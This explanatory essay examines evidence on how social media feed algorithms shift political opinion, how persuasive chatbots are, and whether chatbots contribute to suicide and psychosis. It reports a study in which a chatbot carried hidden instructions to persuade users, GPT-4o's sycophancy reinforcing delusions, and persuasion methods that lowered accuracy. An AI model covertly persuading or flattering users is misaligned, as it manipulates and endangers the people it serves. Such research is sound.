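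Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. This may not mean that the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% after the election, and they attribute much of this to the emergency changes.

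We can roughly estimate how much the emergency changes affected the result. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 59. If the changes had cut that number by 24% throughout the study, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 59/0.76, or about 78. That would still be fewer than the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%. The true correction could be smaller, because the changes affected only about half of the study period, or larger, because a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of their effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

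Guess and colleagues accepted that their control condition had changed. According to Beckwith's *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al* (2024), they replied that this might limit how far the results apply elsewhere but did not invalidate them, because they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm as it was at the time. Meta said it had been open about the changes. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

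The reply is correct about what the experiment measured. But most people want to know what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary month, and the null result on attitudes is weak evidence about that because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily made less likely to spread false claims. The public still doesn't know exactly when Meta made most of the changes or what each one did.

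### Turning the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did not need X's cooperation. In 2023, anyone on X could choose between an algorithmic feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following", so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer.

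Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the algorithm, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological feed. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithm and 626 stayed where they were. Among people who had been on the algorithm, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. Gauthier and colleagues estimated both effects in one regression:

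Yᵢ = α + β₁(Chronoᵢ × Onᵢ) + β₂(Algoᵢ × Offᵢ) + β₃Algoᵢ + Γ′Xᵢ + εᵢ

Here Y is a person's opinion after seven weeks. Chrono and Algo record which feed the person used before the experiment, and On and Off record which one the researchers assigned. X contains other facts about the person, such as age and party. The effect of turning the algorithm on is β₁, and the effect of turning it off is β₂.

Not everyone used the feed they were paid to use. In the final survey, 85% reported keeping to it always or most of the time. Among people who installed a browser extension that let the researchers check, 89% were on the right feed. The main estimates compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. This keeps the groups comparable, but it probably makes the effects look slightly smaller than they were for people who complied.

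Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second, a dropout rate of 17.8%. The paper reports 21.8%, perhaps because it includes people who left partway through the first survey, after the random assignment. Dropouts would bias the results if, say, liberals were especially likely to quit when told to use the algorithm. The dropout rate was almost identical for the two assigned feeds, but slightly higher among people who had to switch (22.7%) than among those who did not (20.9%). To test how much this could matter, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, a method that removes people from the group with fewer dropouts until the groups' losses match. The effect is calculated twice, once without that group's highest scorers and once without its lowest. The researchers concluded that dropouts did not explain their findings.

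Turning on the algorithm moved several opinions in a conservative direction. Republican-favoured issues, such as immigration and crime, rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points as a share of people's policy priorities (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). This is a change in an average, so it doesn't mean that 4.7% of people changed sides. People who switched to the algorithm were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

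Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index to guard against chance findings. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would move the median person to about the 55th percentile. A separate measure that combined party identification and affective polarisation did not change. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, with little movement among Democrats, although the sample is too small to be sure.

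### Turning it off

If removing the algorithm undid its effect, the index should have fallen by about 0.12 among people who switched to the chronological feed. Instead it rose by 0.017, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. This part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other, so a small sample can't explain why the index didn't fall.

The averages for the four groups suggest what may have happened.

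| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-favoured priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The three groups that used the algorithm at some point in 2023 ended up with similar opinions. The people who stayed on the chronological feed were less conservative on every measure. We would expect this if the algorithm changes people's opinions fairly quickly and the change lasts. But the experiment assigned people at random only between the first two columns and between the last two. People in the first two columns had chosen a different feed from people in the last two, and may have differed from them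 politically before the experiment.

To see why removing a cause can fail to reveal its effect, let Y(past, present) be a person's opinion, with 1 for the algorithm and 0 for the chronological feed. The total effect of the algorithm on someone who has always used it is then

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)].

An experiment that turns the algorithm off measures only the part of its effect that disappears when the algorithm does. If the whole effect lasts, the experiment will find no effect, however large it is. The extra opioid prescribing that continued after Practice Fusion's alert ended is consistent with this kind of lasting effect. Guess and colleagues studied people who had already been using Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms, so their experiment also could not detect effects that remained after the algorithms were turned off.

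### The accounts people follow

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Their browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic feed and the first 100 in their chronological feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same, at 33.0% and 32.0%. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%.

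When the algorithm shows someone a post from a conservative activist, they may follow that activist. If they later return to the chronological feed, they will still see the activist's posts because they still follow the account.

The data fit this account. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts afterwards, while switching away from it made no significant difference to whom people followed. The researchers also found that if the people who had switched to the algorithm had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been about 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on that feed throughout. The two groups showed no such difference before the experiment.

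But this evidence comes from few people. Only 556 of those who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, so the 3.7-point rise in the share who followed any conservative account amounts to about ten people. The evidence on posts comes from 599 people who ran the extension at the end, perhaps 150 of whom had started on the chronological feed. The confidence interval for the 9-point difference runs from 2.6 to 15.5.

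The conclusion that the effect lasts also depends on combining results from two different groups. Nobody turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people and measured their opinions afterwards. People who choose a chronological feed may be easier to influence with an algorithm than people who don't. Those who chose one were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that the groups could differ in unmeasured ways, such as in their desire for control.

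Another difficulty is that the algorithm was X's default, so many people on the chronological feed had presumably used it earlier. If its effect never faded, using it again would have affected them less. The effect may last for months but not years, or these people may have stopped using the algorithm before it took its 2023 form.

Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely provide some support for the explanation based on followed accounts. Someone who deactivates Facebook stops seeing both the accounts they follow and the algorithm's choices. Gauthier and colleagues cite Hunt Allcott's 2018 deactivation experiment, which reduced political polarisation. That result is weaker than it sounds, because much of the change came from a question about which news people had recently seen. Another deactivation experiment, in 2020, reduced support for Trump, but the result did not meet the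 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

To find out whether the same thing happened on Facebook, researchers would have to recruit people who had never used its algorithm and turn it on for them. That would be hard now that almost every large platform uses an algorithm by default.

### From X users to national opinion

About 21% of US adults use X, according to a Pew Research Center figure quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Suppose that 20% of adults use it and that its algorithm had the full 4.7-point effect on all of them. The national average would move by

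0.20 × 4.7 ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

An ordinary poll could not detect a shift of 0.94 points. If 40% of people hold some opinion, a random sample of 1,000 will usually put the figure within 3 points of the truth. A change between two such polls has to exceed about 4.3 points to be statistically significant. A pollster would need about 43,000 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller shift. Even then, the pollster wouldn't know whether X was the cause.

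Multiplying both ends of the confidence interval by 0.20 gives a national effect of 0.1 to 1.7 points. If the share of Americans with some conservative priority had risen by 10 points, the central estimate would explain about a tenth of the rise, which would make the algorithm a real but minor cause.

A shift of 0.9 points could decide a close election if it were in votes, but Gauthier and colleagues measured priorities and opinions about current events. Party identification didn't change, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect on votes. But seven weeks is a short time for people to change parties, so this doesn't rule out an effect on votes.

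### What the calculation leaves out

The 4.7-point effect comes from people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample. If the algorithm influences only people like them, the national effect is 0.20 × 0.24 × 4.7, or about 0.2 points. It could be larger than 0.9 points if people who never change the default are easier to persuade. We can't tell whether they are, because most of them were already using the algorithm when the experiment began. All the participants used X at least several times a month, and the effect is probably smaller for people who rarely open it.

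The effect measured over seven weeks may also be smaller or larger than the effect over several years. The effect will grow if people keep following new conservative accounts. But the people who switched to the algorithm ended up with opinions much like those of people who had used it all along, so most of the effect may come early.

The calculation assumes that X affects only its users. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that journalists and political leaders are very active on X and carry what they see there into newspapers and parliamentary debates. This influence would reach both groups in the experiment, so a comparison between them would miss it, and the national effect could be larger than 0.9 points. The effect could also be smaller, for example if non-users dislike what they hear about X and react against it.

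*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) uses a simulation of the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022 to study effects on a whole platform. The model first estimates which posts by politicians and news outlets each user saw, then which of those the user would retweet. When everyone was given a chronological feed in the simulation, users spread their attention across more accounts in every month, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. An experiment that measures one person's opinions at a time would miss such a change.

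The simulation is much weaker evidence than an experiment. Pisani and colleagues compared their model with the real debate, and its monthly estimates of how divided the audiences were had a correlation of 0.61 with the real figures. But they had no Italian debate without the algorithm to compare it with. Also, a change in who retweets whom might not change what people think.

X's algorithm has also changed since 2023. An audit from late 2024 suggests that it still favoured the right then. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) created 1,120 accounts and had a language model run each one as an American with a particular background and political views. X showed the accounts more than 200,000 posts in the 24 days from election day. The algorithmic feed contained more right-leaning content than the chronological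 one, but not significantly more left-leaning content. For right-leaning accounts, it contained less left-leaning content. The audit measured posts, not opinions, so it supports one step in Gauthier and colleagues' argument but does not test the others.

PPC Land reports that in January 2026 X released the code for a new algorithm, which was based on the design of the language model Grok and had replaced the earlier hand-written rules. The result from 2023 may not apply to the new algorithm, and even the direction of the effect could change. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain that such algorithms promote whatever attracts the most engagement, which happened to be conservative content in the US in 2023. In another country or year it could be something else. A researcher studying ten years of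 public opinion would therefore have to add up the effects of many algorithms, most of which nobody tested while they were in use.

### Persuasion by chatbots

A feed influences people through posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot can make the argument itself, and randomised experiments show that it can do so well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. In a follow-up to an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

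The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than asking it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In other experiments, reported in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, researchers assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the leading candidates in a US, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI also affected behaviour such as signing petitions.

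Multiplying these effects by the number of chatbot users would be a mistake. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a model meant to change their minds, whereas most people use chatbots for other things. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the difference this makes. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters in three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, some of those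 people had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the same policy.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The effect of hidden persuasion is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point change in support isn't statistically significant. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group, even after the researchers added economics stories and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did mention basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

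Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people who received at least one hidden argument because of the instructions, which is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants with more natural openings for hidden arguments received more than twice as many as those with few, but were no more persuaded. Timing may explain some of the rest of the gap, because the researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation but up to eight weeks after a hidden argument, by which time its effect could have faded. The effect was larger, at about 0.1, among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the day before the final survey, but these people may have differed from the rest, so this is only weak evidence that the effect fades.

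Some features of the experiment would make hidden persuasion look more effective than it is in ordinary life. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views. Other features would make it look less effective. The researchers only gave the model instructions, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive and keep trying for years.

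None of these experiments measured chatbots' effect on national opinion. To estimate that, we would also need to know how often chatbots discuss politics with people and which side they take. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote, according to figures cited by Velez and colleagues. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that people ask for more political information near elections, so an average week understates how much chatbots could matter when people are deciding how to vote.

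The direction of the arguments matters just as much. The hidden chatbot argued against each person's view of basic income. If every chatbot did this, people would move towards the middle and the national average might hardly change. The average would move much more if one widely used chatbot took the same side with everybody. But even if 30% of adults used such a chatbot and it moved each of them by the 1 point that Velez and colleagues estimated, national opinion would shift by 0.3 points, far too little for a poll to detect.

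In all these experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to take. People who ask a commercial chatbot about an election normally get whatever answer its ordinary training produces, which could move opinion either way or not at all. To measure this, researchers could randomly encourage some people to use an ordinary chatbot for political questions throughout a campaign and compare their opinions with those of people who weren't encouraged.

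## Chatbots, suicide and psychosis

Families of people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots have sued several AI companies. It's easy to slide from such deaths to the idea that chatbots are driving up suicide in general, but that runs together three claims:

1. A chatbot contributed to a particular person's death.
2. Chatbots raise the risk of suicide among the people who use them.
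3. Chatbots have changed the national suicide rate.

If a chatbot talks one person into suicide and another out of it, it has contributed to a death without raising the average risk among users. If chatbots raise the risk for only a small group of users, the national suicide rate may not visibly change. Researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, as they could with chatbots that argued about politics, so most of the evidence comes from observing people who already use chatbots.

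### One death

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents, her best friend and her therapist didn't know how serious her condition was. Months later, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop, in which it had been acting as a therapist called Harry. ChatGPT had recommended 988, the US suicide and crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from confiding in other people. Her parents chose not to sue.

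A log like this is unusually good evidence of exposure because an investigator can read the conversation and check whether the chatbot encouraged the person, gave her dangerous information or urged her to tell someone.

But chat logs don't record what would have happened without the chatbot. Without ChatGPT, Rottenberg might have told her therapist about her suicidal thoughts, and the therapist could have acted. Or she might have told nobody, as some suicidal people did long before chatbots existed. Her confiding only in ChatGPT is consistent with either possibility.

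If a user wrote that they were about to confide in their mother, the chatbot advised against it and they stayed silent, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot made a difference. A bland reply several weeks before a death would be very weak evidence. Logs leave out most of what happens offline, such as illness, drug use and arguments. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a clinical case report, doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause, though the episode might not have happened without it.

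### What OpenAI counted

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The newsletter Platformer converted the estimates into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
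|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

NPR gives a higher figure of 1.35 million people a week for suicidal planning or intent, but NPR applied the same 0.15% to a later count of 900 million users rather than measuring distress again. OpenAI has since released its first report on teenagers' use, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). A failed alert is evidence that a safeguard doesn't work, but it doesn't show how many teenagers ChatGPT has harmed or helped.

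The October 2025 estimates measure distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. A chatbot that helped every suicidal person who wrote to it would still have suicidal users, and might attract more of them as its reputation grew. To estimate harm, OpenAI would need to know how many of these people would have been suicidal that week without ChatGPT. The company also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced by 65% the rate of responses that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm, but this figure describes the model's behaviour rather than what happened to users.

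The figures are uncertain even as counts of distress. OpenAI warns that its system will produce some false positives if it is to catch a useful share of real cases. If 0.10% of users were truly planning suicide, and the system detected 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 0.15% of users. Nearly half of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI also says that later measurements may not be comparable with these, because its definitions and tools will change.

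### Deaths by coincidence

Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, put the number of suicides worldwide at 720,000 to 800,000 a year. That is between 9 and 10 for every 100,000 people. Using the lower rate, the expected number among ChatGPT's users is

800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000.

Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone and its users were typical of the world's population, about 72,000 people a year, or 1,400 a week, would die by suicide within a week or so of using it. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, which is more than 800 times as many, so the number of people flagged is a very poor guide to the number who die.

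However, ChatGPT's users differ from the general population. Young children, who rarely die by suicide, probably make up a smaller share of users than of the world's population, which would raise the expected number of suicides among users. That number also depends on where users live. The US had 48,824 suicides in 2024, or about 14 per 100,000 people, and at that rate about 115,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year. Users in countries with lower suicide rates would bring the figure down. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the user base is becoming more global and more diverse, so the expected number of deaths can change from year to year even if the number of users and ChatGPT's effect on them stay the same.

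Some of these people will have talked to ChatGPT about suicide. If one in twenty of the 72,000 had, 3,600 deaths a year would leave a disturbing log even if the chatbot had no effect. The number of such logs is therefore weak evidence that chatbots raise the risk, although the content of a particular log may be strong evidence about that death. A real effect would also be hard to detect. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 5%, it would cause 3,600 extra deaths a year, and nobody could distinguish them from the other 72,000 by looking at who had used it.

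### Relative risk in court

To find out whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers have to compare users with similar people who don't use them. The relative risk (RR) is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among comparable unexposed people. If the comparison is fair, the attributable fraction, or the share of exposed people's cases that the exposure caused, is

(RR − 1)/RR.

Suppose 18 in every 100,000 users die by suicide in a year, and 9 would have died without chatbots. The relative risk (RR) is 2, and 9 of the 18 deaths are excess, so the attributable fraction is 50%. An RR of 1.1 gives an attributable fraction of 9%, and an RR of 3 gives 67%.

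A relative risk (RR) of 2 matters in US courts because someone who sues for an injury normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused it. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a swine flu vaccine and the nerve disorder Guillain–Barré syndrome, a federal court reasoned that an RR above 2 means a more than 50% chance that the vaccine caused a given case. Not all courts accept this reasoning. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's list of such decisions, includes a 1999 appeals court decision that rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis of radiation injuries.

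The threshold can mislead when the RR is an average over very different people. If chatbots had no effect on nine in ten users but multiplied the risk by six for the rest, and everyone started with the same risk, the average RR would be 1.5 and the attributable fraction would be 33%, so every claim would fail. But for the vulnerable tenth, the true attributable fraction would be 83%.

Benefits can also conceal harms. If chatbots cause four deaths and prevent four others, the RR is 1 and the formula gives an attributable fraction of zero. Some evidence suggests that chatbots can help. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports a three-week randomised trial in which both a therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT reduced depressive symptoms compared with no intervention. SmarterArticles (2026), in *The Unproven Cure*, describes a meta-analysis of 39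 trials that found small improvements in depression and anxiety, but 35 of the trials had a high risk of bias. These findings make a mixture of benefits and harms plausible, but they do not show that chatbots prevent suicide.

Death totals can also hide harm when an exposure makes people die sooner. Suppose an exposure makes 100 people die a year earlier than they otherwise would have. The death totals over ten years may be almost the same with and without the exposure, even though it harmed all 100. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for US judges, gives this kind of acceleration as a reason not to rely on a doubling of risk. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes this, arguing that researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after exposure. That helps if they have precise dates, which they rarely have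 for chatbot use.

Some AI injuries can be shown only for groups. Suppose that 6,000 users die by suicide and a reliable study finds a relative risk of 1.2. Chatbots then caused about 1,000 of the deaths, but no one can tell which. Each family loses in court because its claim has only a 17% chance of being right, so the company pays for none of the 1,000 deaths. With a relative risk of 2.5, every family could win, although 2,400 of the 6,000 users would have died anyway. A court could instead treat the users as a group, base damages on the number of excess deaths, and divide the money among the families.

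Whether courts could handle chatbot deaths this way depends partly on what the users had in common. A single faulty update that reached all of them would be a good basis for a joint claim. But chatbots adapt to each person, so a company can argue that no two users had the same conversation.

### Whether distressed people seek out chatbots

No study has reliably estimated the relative risk of suicide among chatbot users. Suicide is rare, so even if chatbots doubled an annual risk of 9 in 100,000, researchers would need to follow about 260,000 users and as many non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Depression is common enough to study in a much smaller group.

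Parikh and colleagues propose a study of 13- to 17-year-olds who have never been diagnosed with depression. Researchers would measure each teenager's chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs. They would then count new depressive episodes, based on either a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. The analysis would adjust for earlier mental health, family income and education, social media use and relationships with other teenagers.

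Adjusting for earlier mental health is crucial because distressed teenagers may seek out chatbots. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers without a diagnosis, 200 already feel low. Of these, 60% use chatbots daily, compared with 20% of the others. Whether or not they use chatbots, 30% of the low group and 5% of the others later develop depression.

| | Daily users | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
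| Already felt low | 120 | 80 |
| Did not feel low | 160 | 640 |
| Later developed depression | 44 | 56 |
| Risk | 15.7% | 7.8% |

The relative risk is 2, so the formula gives an attributable fraction of about 50%, even though chatbots had no effect on anyone. Excluding teenagers with a diagnosis doesn't fix this, because none of those who felt low had one. Comparing daily users who already felt low with non-users who felt equally low would correctly show no difference in risk.

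Measuring mood once at the start isn't enough either. A teenager's mood in March may affect how much they use a chatbot in April, which may affect their mood in May. The mood in March is then a confounder, but it may also be a result of chatbot use in February. If researchers ignore it, they mistake the effect of earlier distress for an effect of chatbots, and if they adjust for it in the ordinary way, they may remove part of a real effect. Parikh and colleagues therefore call for methods designed for exposures that change over time. They also warn that chatbot use may displace activities such as sleep or seeing friends, and that the chatbot will change during the year.

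Existing surveys can't settle whether AI use worsens mental health or poor mental health leads people to use AI more. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. It found at least moderate depressive symptoms in 32% of daily AI users and 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms. Because these symptoms are common, that corresponds to a relative risk of only about 1.2. If AI use were the cause, about 17% of cases among daily users would be attributable to it.

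Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that depression leading to AI use would explain their results just as well. People who used AI several times a day had slightly milder symptoms, on average, than those who used it once a day. This is weak evidence against the idea that symptoms worsen steadily with use, since the difference is well within the margin of error. Following people over time helps to show which came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

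Random assignment removes this problem, and researchers can ethically ask people to use AI less. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the other group's. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or wider wellbeing.

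Loneliness could be one way that chatbots contribute to suicide, but this experiment did little to test this because about 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. People who depend on a chatbot for comfort may also have been less willing to give it up for $40 a week.

### Psychiatric records

Hospital records contain the serious cases that surveys miss. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases. It seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only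 three cases.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search in Denmark that found 38 psychiatric patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness. Delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders were the most common problems. The notes of another 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

Counts like these are almost certainly too low, because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots. A rising count also doesn't prove that the problem is growing. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish study, told Healthcare in Europe that greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the increase he saw. The doctors' judgements about cause are also uncertain, since a person who is becoming psychotic may talk obsessively to a chatbot because of the illness.

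Among the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. That's plausible, but doctors may also ask more about recent behaviour when a patient first becomes psychotic. The researchers say their prevalence of 0.013% converges with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two figures aren't comparable. Theirs is the share of patients with a documented case over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of users with possible signs in a single week.

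Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. GPT-4o was known for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which might reinforce a delusion. But far more people were using chatbots by then. Suppose ChatGPT averaged 100 million weekly users in the 17 months before GPT-4o and 500 million in the 23 months after it. About 87% of use would have come after the release, so we would expect 24 of the 28 cases after it even if GPT-4o was no worse than earlier models. Those averages are guesses, but they show that the timing alone is very weak evidence against GPT-4o.

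### Model updates as natural experiments

A sudden change to a chatbot could provide better evidence, because use grows gradually while an update can change what users are exposed to overnight. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter people so much that many complained. OpenAI withdrew the update the same month. Users hadn't chosen the change, and OpenAI didn't time it in response to their mental health. The withdrawal should also have let researchers check whether any harm went away.

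*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Of these, 86 gave a date for when the harm began, and most of the dates fell between April and September 2025. This seems to match the timing of the update, but Morrin and colleagues note that chatbot use was also growing and that ChatGPT gained the ability to remember earlier conversations in the same month as the update. The support group's form opened in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report recent harms. If the withdrawn update was the main cause, we'd expect new cases to become rarer from May, unless delusions take months to develop or GPT-4o remained too sycophantic after the withdrawal.

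Deaths are an even harder outcome to use, because the update was available so briefly. The US has about 940 suicides a week, with a standard deviation of about 31 from chance. Suppose that a third of Americans used ChatGPT while the update was live, and that it raised their risk by 10% for a week. The update would have caused about 31 extra deaths, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. Weekly emergency visits for psychosis or suicidal thoughts would be a better outcome, because there are many more of them. Researchers could compare ChatGPT users with users of other chatbots, which OpenAI's update didn't affect, but few medical records show which chatbot a patient used.

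OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025 lasted much longer. But many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and complained that the rapport they had built was missing from its replacement. If distress rose after the switch, the cause could be the loss of a familiar companion, even if GPT-5 was safer for new users. Comparing the months before and after would combine the two effects. OpenAI also kept changing GPT-5, and in October it updated how the model handles people in crisis.

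When AI companies expect an update to be safer, they could run a much better test by releasing it to randomly chosen users a few weeks before everyone else. They would have to use the same software to detect signs of distress in both groups' conversations. Even then, those signs would be a poor measure on their own, because a warmer model might lead more people to mention suicidal thoughts without making anyone more suicidal. With users' consent, researchers could compare the two groups' hospital records instead.

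### The national suicide rate

Chatbots can't have caused most of the long rise in the US suicide rate. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) reports that the rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and has stayed near record highs. The number of suicides has barely changed since chatbots became popular.

This makes a large effect on ordinary users unlikely. If a share p of the population uses chatbots, the share of all suicides that would not have happened without them is

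p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)].

If a third of people use chatbots and this doubles their risk of suicide, chatbots would account for 25% of suicides, assuming that users and non-users would otherwise have the same risk. That would be about 12,200 of the suicides in 2024, and there would have been only 36,600 without chatbots. To hide this increase, something else would have to have cut suicides by a quarter within a few years, at just the right pace. If chatbots raised users' risk by only 10%, they would cause about 1,600 deaths a year, which an ordinary improvement elsewhere could offset. If the harm is confined to a few hundred people, yearly variation would hide it.

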